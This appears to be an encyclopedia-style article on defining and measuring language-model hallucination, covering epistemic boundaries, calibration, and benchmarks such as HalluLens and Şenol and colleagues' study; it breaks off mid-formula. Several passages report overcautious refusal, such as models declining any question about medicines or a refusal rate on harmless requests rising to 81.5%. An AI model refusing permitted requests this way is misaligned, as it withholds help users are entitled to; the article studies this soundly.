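# Hallucination as output beyond a language model's epistemic boundary

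## What it means to answer beyond what a model knows

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of writing to continue text, which lets it answer questions, summarise documents or write code. It sometimes produces fluent, plausible but unsupported statements, which researchers call hallucinations, though they disagree about what support a statement needs. Much of the literature applies the word to any false statement. A narrower usage reserves it for statements beyond the model's *epistemic boundary*, which is the limit of what the model has grounds to assert, given what it learned in training, the text the user supplied and what it can look up.

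Whether an answer is false is separate from whether it lies beyond a model's epistemic boundary. Suppose someone asks two models in what year a small town opened its railway station. One learned the year in training but still gets it wrong. The other was never trained on it and makes up a wrong year. Both have made a *factual error*, a statement that is false regardless of what the model knew, but only the invented year lies beyond the model's boundary. If the invented year happened to be right, it would be a *lucky guess*, which is not an error but is still an assertion without grounds.

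### Answering from the weights

The cleanest way to study this is with *closed-book questions*, which a model must answer without documents or tools. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) named the task in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, by analogy with a student who sits an exam without notes.

The model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, the program picks one and appends it, and this repeats until the answer is complete. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of the chosen tokens. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, the millions or billions of values that training adjusts until the model predicts its training text well. The weights also store the facts the model can reproduce without help, which are called its *parametric knowledge*.

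Roberts and colleagues further trained the T5 family of models, which had learned to fill gaps in web text, on questions and answers with no documents attached. On a test of quiz questions, scores rose with model size, from 29.1% for a model with 220 million weights to 50.1% for one with 11 billion. They noted as a drawback that the model "hallucinates realistic-looking answers when it is unsure". Some token always has the highest probability, so a model asked for a year gives one, whether or not the training text contained the right year. It answers "I don't know" only if training has made those words the more likely continuation.

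Even plain errors were hard to count. Each test question has a list of *gold answers*, and a script marks anything else wrong. When Roberts and colleagues checked by hand 150 answers that the script had marked wrong, only 62% were actually wrong. Twenty were correct but worded differently from the gold answer, twenty were correct but missing from the list, and seventeen were responses to questions that nobody could answer without knowing the date or the article the question was based on.

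For most models, nobody outside the company can check whether a fact was in the training text. In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) avoided this problem by using nanochat, a family of small models whose training corpus is public. For each question, they retrieved the hundred most promising documents from the corpus, searched them for the gold answer, and used another language model to discard coincidental matches. Of 3,610 questions that people had typed into Google, 66.2% had their answer somewhere in the corpus, but models with 1.9 billion weights got only about 20% of those right from memory. The larger models were more than twice as accurate when the answer appeared in more than fifty documents as when it appeared in one to five.

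So a fact can be in the training data but outside the *knowledge boundary*, the part of the epistemic boundary that concerns facts learned in training. The rest of the epistemic boundary changes more easily. When Gu and colleagues put the relevant passage into the prompt, the same models answered roughly half of the questions correctly without any change to their weights.

### Signs of doubt

The simplest alternative to an unqualified answer is *abstention*, which the survey *Know Your Limits* (2024) defines as "the refusal to answer a query". The survey also treats expressions of uncertainty as a kind of abstention, but it is better to keep the two separate when counting answers. An abstention gives no answer, while a *hedged answer* gives one with an explicit sign of doubt ("possibly 1911"). A *confident error* is a wrong answer with no such sign.

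Wording is only one clue to how sure a model is. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) also list token probabilities and the confidence a model states when asked ("I am 80% sure"), and they warn that these clues can disagree within a single model. A tester can also use *sampling*, which means asking the same question several times with randomness switched on, so that the model doesn't always pick the top token and its answers can differ. Getting the same name nine times out of ten suggests high *intrinsic confidence*, which is how sure the model is by its own signals, while getting ten different names suggests low confidence. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) tests this kind of agreement, among other signals.

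A good confidence score needs both *calibration* and *discrimination*. A score is calibrated if, among all answers given confidence p, a share p are right. It discriminates if it separates right answers from wrong ones case by case. Because calibration is measured over many answers together, a score can be calibrated without discriminating. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the example of a model that assigns 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help find the wrong answers.

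The usual measure of discrimination is *AUROC* (short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", and sometimes just AUC). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, of one right and one wrong answer drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of such bets that win. If three right answers have confidence 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.3, the right answer ranks higher in five of the six pairs, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so adding the same amount to each leaves it unchanged. A score can therefore discriminate well and still be badly calibrated.

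Published AUROC values for realistic factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85, according to Yona and colleagues. They argue that most progress on factual accuracy has come from expanding models' knowledge boundary by storing more facts, and little from improving models' awareness of that boundary. AUROC measures this awareness imperfectly because it sorts answers into right and wrong. A lucky guess counts as right, so giving it low confidence lowers a model's score even though the low confidence is appropriate.

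Low confidence is ambiguous in another way, which *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates with lakes. Suppose a model writes that Vänern is the largest lake in Finland and gives "Finland" a probability of 5%. Only one answer is correct (Sweden), and the model could have learned it with more training. Uncertainty that comes from a model's lack of knowledge is called *epistemic uncertainty*. Suppose the model then writes "Sweden has beautiful lakes", again with 5% on the last word. "Landscapes" or "cities" would have fit just as well, and no amount of training will settle which comes next. This is *aleatoric uncertainty*, which arises because the text can continue in several ways, and it has no bearing on whether the model has reached its boundary.

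Ahdritz and colleagues used *linear probes* to separate the two. These are simple classifiers that learn to read a property from a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while predicting the next token. To label the training data, they compared a small model with a larger one. Where the small model was unsure and the larger one nearly certain, they attributed the small model's uncertainty to ignorance. The probes distinguished these cases from the rest almost perfectly on Wikipedia text and transferred well to computer code. However, the labels reflect gaps in the larger model's knowledge, and on realistic text, where one kind of case is much more common than the other, the probes missed too many cases of ignorance to be a practical detector.

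### Five things to compare an answer with

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) begins with a prompt containing the statement that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, followed by the question of where he lives. The model replies that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. Someone who works on summarisation might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the prompt, while someone who works on general questions would call it true because it matches the real world. Neither is mistaken, since they are checking the reply against different sources.

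They propose that anyone who uses the word "hallucination" declare three choices. The reference world W defines what counts as true. It consists of a set of possible states, a set of possible histories, and rules for which combinations are admissible. The view V is the part of W that the model has access to. The conflict policy P determines which source takes precedence when sources disagree. Together these choices determine a truth function, which labels each claim in the output true, false or unknown. The output contains a hallucination if and only if at least one claim is labeled false.

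In one of their cases, a model has to summarise an article in which a company's revenue missed expectations. W is the article, V is all of it, and P ranks the article above everything else, so a summary in which the company "exceeded" expectations contains a false claim. In another case, a user asks who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature. W is the official record, V is empty, and P ranks the record above the model's memory. The model names Haruki Murakami, but the winner was Jon Fosse, so the answer is a hallucination.

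Liu and colleagues add that they "do not call every wrong answer a hallucination". A web agent that reads a page correctly but clicks the wrong button has made a planning error, and a model that is unsure but has learned to sound certain shows a fault in its incentives. They reserve the word for false beliefs about the reference world. But their formula evaluates only claims. It returns "false" for Murakami whether the model had never encountered Fosse's name, had learned it but failed to produce it, or was unsure but answered confidently. The scheme therefore works very well for sorting other people's definitions, but whether it draws an epistemic boundary depends on what is used as W.

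**The supplied text** is the oldest standard for judging output. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) splits hallucinations into two kinds. Output is *intrinsic* when it contradicts the source, as when a summary gives 2021 as the year the first Ebola vaccine was approved and the source gives 2019. It is *extrinsic* when the source neither supports nor contradicts it, as when a summary adds that China has started trials of a COVID-19 vaccine and the article never mentions China. The survey describes such additions as "not always erroneous", since they may be true facts from elsewhere. The scheme of Liu and colleagues, which was meant to cover earlier definitions, labels these additions unknown and does not count unknown claims as hallucinations. It therefore excludes the extrinsic kind unless someone adds a rule that unsupported claims are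 false. Later writers kept the word "extrinsic" for claims that the prompt cannot settle and judged them by an outside standard, though not all by the same one.

Most readers would check a model's output against the world. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "factuality hallucination" for output that conflicts with verifiable facts, and has a separate category for output that strays from the user's text or instructions. Its examples of factuality hallucination are a claim that Thomas Edison developed the first practical telephone, which the historical record contradicts, and a claim that building the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger", an animal for which no record exists.

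In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) apply this standard to every possible input. They posit a function f that gives the one correct output for each input, and a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, its output differs from f's on at least one input. To prove that every model hallucinates, they number all the models in a list, counting each stage of training as a separate entry, and number all possible inputs. They then construct f so that its output for input 1 differs from model 1's, its output for input 2 differs from model 2's, and so on, which makes every model on the list wrong on at least one input. In a variant, f's output for input i differs from the outputs of all models up to i, which makes every model wrong on infinitely many inputs.

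The proof is sound, but it shows less than the title suggests. It establishes that for any list of models, an f can be constructed that those models fail to match, but it doesn't estimate how often models err on the questions people ask. The definition also, oddly, counts "I don't know" as a hallucination wherever f contains a proper answer, just as it counts an invented answer, while a lucky guess is treated as correct.

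Using **the training data** as the boundary reverses that last verdict. The benchmark *HalluLens* (2025) measures extrinsic hallucination against the model's training data. Under this standard, as the survey *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) explains, a true statement that no training document supports is still a hallucination. Read literally, the survey's formula checks each document separately, so it would also count a sound conclusion drawn from two documents as a hallucination. The standard can also be too lenient, because a model doesn't retain everything in its training data. The nanochat models failed on about four in five questions whose answers were in their corpus, and a model that hasn't retained a fact is no better able to answer than if the fact had been absent from training.

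**The model's own knowledge** is the standard that fixes this problem, but it is much harder to observe. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) ask 3,000 questions that should lie outside that knowledge. The questions concern invented entities, events after the model's training ended, very obscure facts, and values missing from a document in the prompt. The study records whether the model abstains, hedges, or answers flatly, and whether a flat answer is right. The model almost certainly doesn't know the answers in three of the four groups, but Şenol, Bernard and Liu acknowledge that they only expect it not to know the obscure facts. If it does know one, its answer will look like a guess.

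**The model's own confidence** is the remaining candidate for the boundary. *HalluScore* (2026) uses it, and counts a wrong answer given with a sign of doubt as an ordinary error rather than a hallucination.

Liu and colleagues argue against treating confidence as central to hallucination. They imagine an agent whose picture of a web page leaves out the "Submit" button. If the agent is well calibrated, it may admit that it does not know how to proceed. It then makes no false claim, but the form stays unsent. This is a fair point about usefulness, but in making it they also concede that an agent can be ignorant without hallucinating. The epistemic boundary is meant to identify the step from ignorance to assertion.

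### Three boundaries around a fact

Judging a model's output against its own knowledge requires a definition of "knows." The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) offers a formal one. Let k be a piece of knowledge, Q the set of all question-and-answer pairs (q, a) that express it, and Q̂ the subset that a tester actually tries. Let P(a | q) be the probability that the model gives answer a to question q, and ε a threshold. The survey uses these terms to define three boundaries, each enclosing the one before.

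- The **outward** boundary contains k if P(a | q) > ε for every pair in Q̂. A model that answers "Stockholm" however the tester asks for the capital of Sweden has that fact inside its outward boundary.
- The **parametric** boundary contains k if P(a | q) > ε for at least one pair in Q. Suppose a model fails on "Who supervised Oppenheimer's doctorate?" but completes "Oppenheimer took his doctorate at Göttingen under" with "Max Born". The fact is in the weights, and the direct question did not bring it out.
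- The **universal** boundary contains k if Q is not empty, which is to say that people know the fact and can put it as a question with an answer. Fosse's Nobel Prize is inside it even for a model whose training text stops in 2022, though no phrasing will draw his name from that model as the answer.

Outside all three lies what nobody knows, such as the name of the first person to bake bread.

Of these, a tester can observe only the outward boundary directly. One success is enough to place a fact inside the parametric boundary, but placing it outside would require the model to fail on every possible phrasing. Nobody can try them all, so evidence that a model does not know something is always provisional. The definition must also exclude from Q any prompt that gives the answer away, or every fact would count as known.

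The threshold can misclassify what a model knows in both directions. On a yes-or-no question, a model that doesn't know the answer may assign a probability of 0.5 to each option, and a tester who sets ε at 0.4 would credit it with knowledge. A model that knows a fact well can also fall below the threshold if it splits its probability between "Born" and "Max Born". A deeper problem, which the survey acknowledges, is that it never defines knowledge itself and only points to it through the questions that express it.

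### Two models with the same error rate

Suppose someone has drawn the boundary correctly for two models and asks each one 100 closed-book questions. For each model, 60 questions fall inside the boundary and 40 fall outside.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, inside the boundary | 52 | 6 | 2 | 60 |
| Model A, outside the boundary | 4 | 26 (8 hedged) | 10 | 40 |
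| Model B, inside the boundary | 30 | 28 | 2 | 60 |
| Model B, outside the boundary | 0 | 4 | 36 | 40 |

Models A and B each give 32 wrong answers, an error rate of 32%, so a test that measures only factual errors gives them the same score. But Model A answers 30 of the 40 questions it has no grounds to answer, while Model B answers 4.

A is more accurate overall, with 56 right answers to B's 30. It is also more accurate on the questions it attempted, with 56 of 88 right (64%) compared with 30 of 62 (48%) for B. A user who wants answers and can check them would reasonably prefer A. The two models' errors have different causes and need different fixes, which these figures don't show. Of A's 32 errors, 26 come from questions where it should have abstained or looked something up. Of B's 32 errors, 28 concern facts it has learned, and teaching it to abstain more would not help it produce those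 facts.

An error rate does not capture A's four lucky guesses. They raise its accuracy, although they come from the same habit that produced the 26 errors. Comparing two scores that Şenol and colleagues define can reveal these guesses. The first score is the share of outside questions on which a model abstains or hedges, which is 18 out of 40 (45%) for A and 36 out of 40 (90%) for B. The second is the share on which it avoids a flat false answer, which is 22 out of 40 (55%) for A and again 90% for B. If A gave its four correct answers without hedging, they account for the whole ten-point gap between its two scores.

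Four correct answers in forty is a generous allowance for open questions. Gu and colleagues asked a nanochat model the questions whose answers they had not found in its corpus. It matched the gold answer on 0.8% of the Google queries and 1.5% of a second set drawn from Wikipedia. Some of those matches may be facts that the search missed. The rate depends heavily on the form of the question, since guessing alone will get half of a yes-or-no test right.

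Errors inside the boundary are the opposite case, because the model had what it needed to answer correctly. The error rate includes these errors without distinguishing them. They are easiest to identify when the answer is in the text given to the model. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) tests models on small grid worlds, chess positions and computer-terminal sessions, with a program tracking the true state throughout. Some grid-world questions required only reading the current description. GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, got 34.9% of these wrong, and GPT-5.5 got 0.4% wrong. When asked what would happen next under the world's rules, GPT-5.5 was wrong 25.3% of the time. The benchmark counts all of these errors as hallucinations because the claims are false in the reference world. Under the epistemic-boundary definition, misreading the description is an ordinary error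 because the model had been given the answer.

The example took the boundary as given, but in practice someone has to estimate it, and the estimate has to rest on evidence other than the answer being judged. If a right answer counted as proof that the model knew and a wrong one as proof that it did not, the estimate would only reproduce the error rate. In the table, A's four lucky guesses would move inside the boundary, while its six errors inside it and B's 28 would move outside. Each model would then have 32 answers beyond the boundary, the same as its number of wrong answers.

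## Consistency with the training data: HalluLens and questions about things that do not exist

A tester can estimate a model's epistemic boundary without looking at its answers by asking questions that clearly fall inside or outside it. A question drawn from a text that the model almost certainly trained on should fall inside, and a question about something the tester has just made up must fall outside. In April 2025, Yejin Bang, Ziwei Ji and colleagues at Meta used both kinds of question in their benchmark *HalluLens*, whose definition of hallucination does not refer to truth.

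### The Olympics and the bookstore

Bang and colleagues say a model hallucinates when its output is inconsistent with its training data or with the text in the prompt. They distinguish this from *factuality*, which is whether the output is correct about the world. Judging factuality requires an outside authority.

The main example in HalluLens is a question about where the latest Summer Olympics took place, as of December 2024. The model's training data ends in September 2023, and it answers that they took place in Tokyo in 2021. This is false, since Paris hosted the Games in 2024, but it agrees with the training data, so HalluLens counts it as a failure of factuality and not as a hallucination. An answer of "Cape Town", which has never hosted the Games, would be an extrinsic hallucination. In another version, the prompt includes a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars, and the user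 asks where they took place according to the document. The model answers "Paris", which is true but is an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the document.

The example for things outside the training data is a bookstore in Hong Kong named Storyhouse. There is no such shop, but the model describes its unique collections. Nobody needs to search the training data to classify this answer, because a shop that doesn't exist has left no records to learn from.

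Separating hallucination from factuality is useful because the two problems need different fixes. Training a model to abstain when unsure stops it from inventing bookstores but doesn't teach it about Paris. Supplying current documents corrects the outdated answer. Bang and colleagues therefore want separate benchmarks. Much of the literature measures hallucination with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions. Bang and colleagues class it as a test of factuality, because a model that repeats a popular myth has often learned it from its training text.

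The verdict on the Olympics is open to doubt, because an answer can agree with the training data and still assert more than the model has grounds for. A model trained until September 2023 has very probably read that the Games take place every four years and that Paris would host the next ones. Its data supports "Tokyo" as of that date, but gives it no reason to assume that no Games have been held since.

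### How the three tasks work

PreciseWikiQA tests short answers, such as the name of the general who relieved Douglas MacArthur in April 1951. Llama-3.1-70B, one of Meta's own models, both writes the questions and marks the answers:

1. From 44,754 good-quality Wikipedia pages, copied in September 2023, a program draws 5,000, spread evenly over ten levels of difficulty. Pages that are more central in Wikipedia's web of links count as easier, since their content probably appears more often in training text.
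2. Llama reads a random section of each page and writes a question that the section alone can answer.
3. In a separate step, Llama answers the question from the section, which supplies the gold answer. If the section doesn't contain an answer, Llama writes a new question. The program filters out answers of more than ten words.
4. The tested model receives the question without the section.
5. Llama judges whether the model abstained. If it did not, Llama compares its answer with the gold answer and marks it correct, incorrect or unverifiable. Incorrect and unverifiable answers both count as hallucinations.

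Human annotators checked 250 of the gold answers and found 97.2% of them correct. About 96% of Llama's verdicts were correct. Each evaluation generates new questions, so a model cannot have memorised them. Even with different questions, the hallucination rate varied by only about one percentage point between runs.

In LongWiki, models must write at least a paragraph, for instance on the effects of Cyclone Bejisa on the island of Réunion. The 250 prompts come from the easier half of the pages, because models would abstain too often on the harder ones. A larger model, Llama-3.1-405B, splits each response into individual claims and checks them against the five most relevant Wikipedia passages. Bang and colleagues leave out web search because it would bring in facts newer than the training data. *Precision* is the share of claims that the passages support. *Recall* compares the number of supported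 claims with a target of 32, so that a model cannot score well by writing one safe sentence. GPT-4o had the highest precision (71%) and Mistral Nemo the lowest (38%). The marking is much less reliable than for short answers, and matched human annotators' judgments on only 76.8% of claims.

NonExistentRefusal tests models with questions about things outside their epistemic boundary. Bang and colleagues made 8,000 names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines by recombining words from real names, as in "Penapis lusitanica", and checked that the results were not in reference databases. They used language models to generate another 1,950 names of businesses, events and brands, which they checked with a search engine. Because models often recognise names they generated themselves, two models proposed names and a third combined them. The tested model receives a plain request for information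 about one of these things, and Llama judges whether the response treats it as real. The share of responses that do so is the *false acceptance rate*.

This yes-or-no verdict has no category for a hedged answer. It can also reward excessive refusal. The Gemma models scored a perfect 0% on invented medicines because they declined to discuss any medicine, real or not.

### The 2025 scores

Bang and colleagues tested ten models with public weights, from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen families, and three commercial models, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o. All thirteen now have successors, so the pattern of results matters more than the ranking. The table gives percentages for six models. The first four columns of figures cover the Wikipedia questions, and the last covers questions about invented things.

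| Model | Abstained | Right | Wrong | Wrong, as a share of answers given | Accepted invented things |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 52.6 | 43.3 | 45.2 | 42.3 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 56.8 | 31.6 | 11.6 | 26.8 | 6.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 48.4 | 13.2 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 56.7 | 19.0 | 24.4 | 56.2 | 36.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 15.9 | 18.4 | 65.6 | 78.1 | 29.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.8 | 17.3 | 74.9 | 81.2 | 86.4 |

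The benchmark's hallucination rate for short answers is the share of given answers that are wrong. Llama-3.1-405B had the lowest rate, at 26.8%, but it abstained on more than half of the questions. GPT-4o almost never abstained and got the most questions right, but it also gave nearly four times as many wrong answers as Llama-3.1-405B.

A model that recognised its boundary would abstain often on invented things and seldom on Wikipedia questions. GPT-4o abstained on about 58% of the invented things and 4% of the Wikipedia questions. Llama-3.1-8B abstained on about 87% of the invented things, but also on 83% of the Wikipedia questions. Claude 3 Haiku abstained slightly more often on the Wikipedia questions (64%) than on the invented things (60%). The comparison is rough, because one task asks for a single fact and the other for a description, but it suggests that a low false acceptance rate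 can come from a general habit of declining. The conference version of *HalluLens*, from July 2025, makes a similar point and suggests that the way developers train models after the initial phase may be responsible. General caution cannot be the whole explanation, because Llama-3.1-405B and Claude 3 Sonnet abstained on the same share of Wikipedia questions, yet Claude 3 Sonnet accepted invented things five times as often.

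PreciseWikiQA fits HalluLens's definition of hallucination less well than NonExistentRefusal does. Llama compares each answer with a gold answer from Wikipedia, not with the tested model's training data, so the hallucination rate is in practice the share of attempted questions that the model gets wrong. Bang and colleagues acknowledge that PreciseWikiQA resembles SimpleQA, a test of factual accuracy that takes about 80% of its questions from Wikipedia, and they report a similar ranking of models on both. If the questions do lie inside the model's epistemic boundary, these wrong answers are ordinary errors rather than hallucinations under the epistemic-boundary definition.

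The benchmark also labels every abstention on a Wikipedia question a "false refusal". This presumes that a model knows whatever it trained on, but the nanochat models did not. Llama-3.1-8B got about half of its attempted questions wrong and would probably have done worse on those it declined, so many of its abstentions were likely appropriate. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) makes the same assumption about Wikipedia, but uses PreciseWikiQA to test whether models abstain when they cannot recall an answer, so the same abstention can count in a model's favour.

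### Four ways to make an answer unavailable

Questions that lie outside the model's epistemic boundary by construction avoid this difficulty. Şenol and colleagues built their September 2026 benchmark around such questions, with 750 in each of four categories: invented entities, later events, obscure facts and missing values. They fixed in advance why each question should be unanswerable. For invented entities, they recorded the checks that nothing by that name exists. For later events, they documented when each claim became true, and for missing values, they left a visible redaction mark in the document.

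The treatment of later events in *HalluLens* conflicts with the Olympics example. Here, an outdated answer given without hedging counts as a false assertion beyond the boundary, whereas *HalluLens* would not count it as a hallucination because it is consistent with the training data.

The benchmark's first two scores, described earlier, are the share of questions on which a model abstains or hedges and the share on which it avoids a flat false answer. The third measures calibration, or how closely the model's confidence in its flat answers matches their accuracy. After each answer the model states its confidence from 0 to 100, and a program sorts the flat answers into ten bins by confidence. For each bin, the program calculates the gap between the average confidence and the share of answers that are right. It then averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin, and subtracts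 the result from 1. Suppose a model gives 80 flat answers with 95% confidence, of which 20% are right, and another 20 with 55% confidence, of which half are right. The weighted average gap is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.61, so the score is 0.39.

Şenol and colleagues combine these scores into an Epistemic Honesty Quotient, with weights of 0.30, 0.45 and 0.25. Avoiding flat falsehoods gets the largest weight, which they say reflects their own judgement about how harmful different errors are. With search, tools and extended reasoning switched off, fourteen models scored between 0.31 (GPT-4o mini) and 0.81 (Claude 5 Sonnet), and Claude models took the first four places. Claude 4.5 Haiku abstained or hedged most often, on 86% of questions. Claude 5 Sonnet did so on 74% but came first because its stated confidence matched its accuracy far better (0.86 against 0.58).

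Şenol and colleagues tested whether low scores were due to poor reading by restoring the missing values in 259 of the documents and asking again. The models answered 99.2% correctly. GPT-5.4-mini got every one right, although its composite score of 0.41 placed it twelfth. In 95.8% of matched pairs, models declined to answer when the value was missing and answered correctly when it was present. This is good evidence that they were responding to the missing information rather than declining every question.

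The other three categories have no such control, because Şenol and colleagues did not ask matching questions about real entities, earlier events or common facts. They acknowledge that abstention there may reflect good judgement, excessive caution or both. A rule-based program sorted the responses into abstentions, hedged answers, and unhedged right or wrong answers. Two people who labelled a sample of 560 responses agreed closely with each other, but the program's agreement with the final human labels was only 0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The program missed many abstentions and hedges, which lowered models' scores for restraint by about 14 percentage points on average. The same four models still led under the human labels, so the broad ordering of the models is more trustworthy than their scores.

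The construction worked better in some categories than in others. Models gave correct answers without hedging to 23.6% of the questions about obscure facts. That is far too many to be lucky guesses on open questions, so a good part of those facts must have been inside some models' boundaries. For later events, the figure was 4.8%. Those answers may be lucky guesses or sound predictions, or the training data may run later than its documented end.

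### Counting only the evidence in view

*Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, April 2026) draws a narrower boundary. Under its definition, a model hallucinates when it presents a completion that comes only from learned patterns as if it were based on evidence, which means text in the prompt, retrieved passages, citations or explicit computation.

The proposed remedy is a gate that blocks poorly supported answers. It combines three signals, each between 0 and 1: the agreement A among three sampled answers, the stability P of the answer when the question is reworded, and the share C of the answer's content words that appear in the supplied text. The *support deficit* is S = 1 − (A + P + C)/3, and the gate blocks any answer with S above 0.55.

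Hintsanen tried this on 50 handmade questions, ten in each of five situations: a sufficient context, a context without the answer, two sources that contradict each other, retrieved text that is on topic but lacks the answer, and an unanswerable question with pressure to answer. GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o answered when they should have abstained on 30–50% of the questions. Instructing the models to abstain when they lacked sufficient evidence lowered this rate to 0–6%. The gate alone lowered it to 18–24%, and using both lowered it to 0–4%.

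The gate failed mainly on contradictory sources, where GPT-4o still answered seven questions out of ten. GPT-4o picked one source and kept to it, which made its answers stable even though the sources disagreed. As a result, A was at least 0.67, P at least 0.46 and C at least 0.26. Even at those minimums, S is 0.54 and the answer passes.

Fifty questions are too few to support more than limited conclusions. Adding the gate to the instruction improved only GPT-3.5-turbo, whose hallucination rate fell from 6% to 4%, a difference of one question. Hintsanen lists the small scale, the handmade questions, the single model family and the lack of significance tests among the study's limits. The study's definition of hallucination also differs greatly from one based on the epistemic boundary. In a further test, with 100 TruthfulQA questions and no context, every answer counted as a hallucination, including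 any correct answer from memory, so all three models had hallucination rates of 100% before intervention.

### Where the stand-ins fail

Treating Wikipedia as a sample of the training data is reasonable for most large models, but they are trained on other text too. When annotators checked 500 claims from LongWiki by hand, they could not verify 5% of them anywhere in Wikipedia. *HalluLens* counts such claims as hallucinations even though another training document may support them. Bang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and add that developers can use the version of Wikipedia that matches their training set. This helps developers test their own models, but it doesn't help outsiders compare models from several companies.

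Later users have also changed the judge. *Lost in Diffusion* (2026), a study of models that do not generate text one token at a time, used Gemini 2.5 Flash to write the questions and mark the answers, so its scores are not directly comparable with the original ones.

A deeper problem is that Bang and colleagues' definition rules out hallucination if any part of the training data supports the output. Taken literally, this means that the answer "Cape Town" would not be a hallucination if one alternate-history story had the city hosting the Olympics, however many pages contradicted it. *HALoGEN* (2025) suggests that false outputs with support in the training data are common in at least one domain. It searched training corpora for the names of software packages that eight models had made up while writing code. For one model, about 72% of the names appeared in the corpora. A programmer who tried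 to install those packages would find nothing, but by the rule in *HalluLens* the model did not hallucinate them. Only one of the eight models, OLMo, has publicly disclosed training data, so for the others the search is an approximation.

Bang and colleagues accept this consequence and treat errors that a model learned from noisy data as failures of factuality. This is coherent, and it suggests a different remedy, since cleaning the data would help with these errors and teaching the model to abstain would not.

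It is also unclear whether a model that declines to describe an invented animal will decline a question about a real but obscure one. *PhantomBench* (2026) defends testing with invented concepts instead of rare ones because answers about rare concepts are hard to check at scale, whereas a tester can be certain that an invented concept does not exist. It also found that models behave similarly on both. Şenol and colleagues' results support this. Across their fourteen models, scores on invented entities and obscure facts had a correlation of 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect linear relation. Scores on invented entities and missing values had a correlation of −0.14, so a model's refusal to describe a fictitious institute does not reliably indicate how it handles information missing from a document. However, differences in how readily models abstain from memory questions in general would produce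 the high correlation even if no model could tell which obscure facts it knew.

In the HalluLens results in *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models, abstention on invented entities more than tripled for the model with 8 billion weights, while its hallucination rate on short questions about real entities did not improve. The model had also become much more reluctant to answer in general. During the last phase of training, its refusal rate on a test of harmless but suspicious-looking requests rose from 3.6% to 81.5%, though some of those requests were reasonable to refuse. The gain on invented entities may therefore owe more to reluctance than to better recognition of the epistemic boundary.

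The form of an invented name can also reveal that it is invented. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), a simple program using only letter sequences separated fabricated names from real ones with an AUROC of 0.786. Such cues would not help a model that relies on them when the name is real. Recombining parts of real names weakens these cues, and GPT-4o did accept 66% of the recombined names in *HalluLens* but only 19% of the brainstormed ones. The two sets of names also covered different subjects, so the form of the names may not be the cause.

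One result suggests that models draw on more than form. Bang and colleagues placed invented businesses and events in cities and countries that books mention rarely, moderately often or very often. Models most often accepted the inventions as real when the place was in the middle group. Bang and colleagues propose that a model can detect that it has little information about obscure places, and has enough information about famous ones to detect that something is missing, while places in between lie near its epistemic boundary. They did not test this explanation. A test would require questions about real but obscure things, and separate evidence of whether the model has the knowledge to answer each one.

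## Facts seen once in training: OpenAI's statistical account of guessing

How often a fact appears in the training text is evidence of whether a model knows it, independent of the model's answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) used this evidence to work out how often a model must get certain facts wrong. Three of the four work at OpenAI, and the fourth, Santosh Vempala, is at Georgia Tech. Their opening example is Adam Kalai's birthday. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with public weights, for the date three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

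The argument follows the two phases of training. In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict a large body of text, and the result is a *base model*. *Post-training* then turns the base model into an assistant. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining leads to errors on facts the model had no way to learn, even if the text contains no mistakes. They also argue that the usual tests then reward models for guessing when they should abstain.

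### From judging statements to generating them

The theory covers only plausible statements and divides them into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. Correct answers and "I don't know" are both valid. A hallucination is any plausible falsehood, regardless of what the model knew or how confident it was. OpenAI's web summary, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), defines hallucinations more narrowly, as cases where "a model confidently generates an answer that isn't true".

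A base model gives every statement x a probability p̂(x). Its error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to statements in E. The theory assumes that the training text contains no errors.

Now suppose that the same model has to judge statements instead of generating them. Half of the statements in this test come from the training distribution, and the other half are errors drawn at random, each equally likely. The model accepts a statement if it would generate it with a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Otherwise it rejects the statement. If err_iiv is the share of statements it misjudges ("iiv" stands for "Is it valid?"), then

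err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

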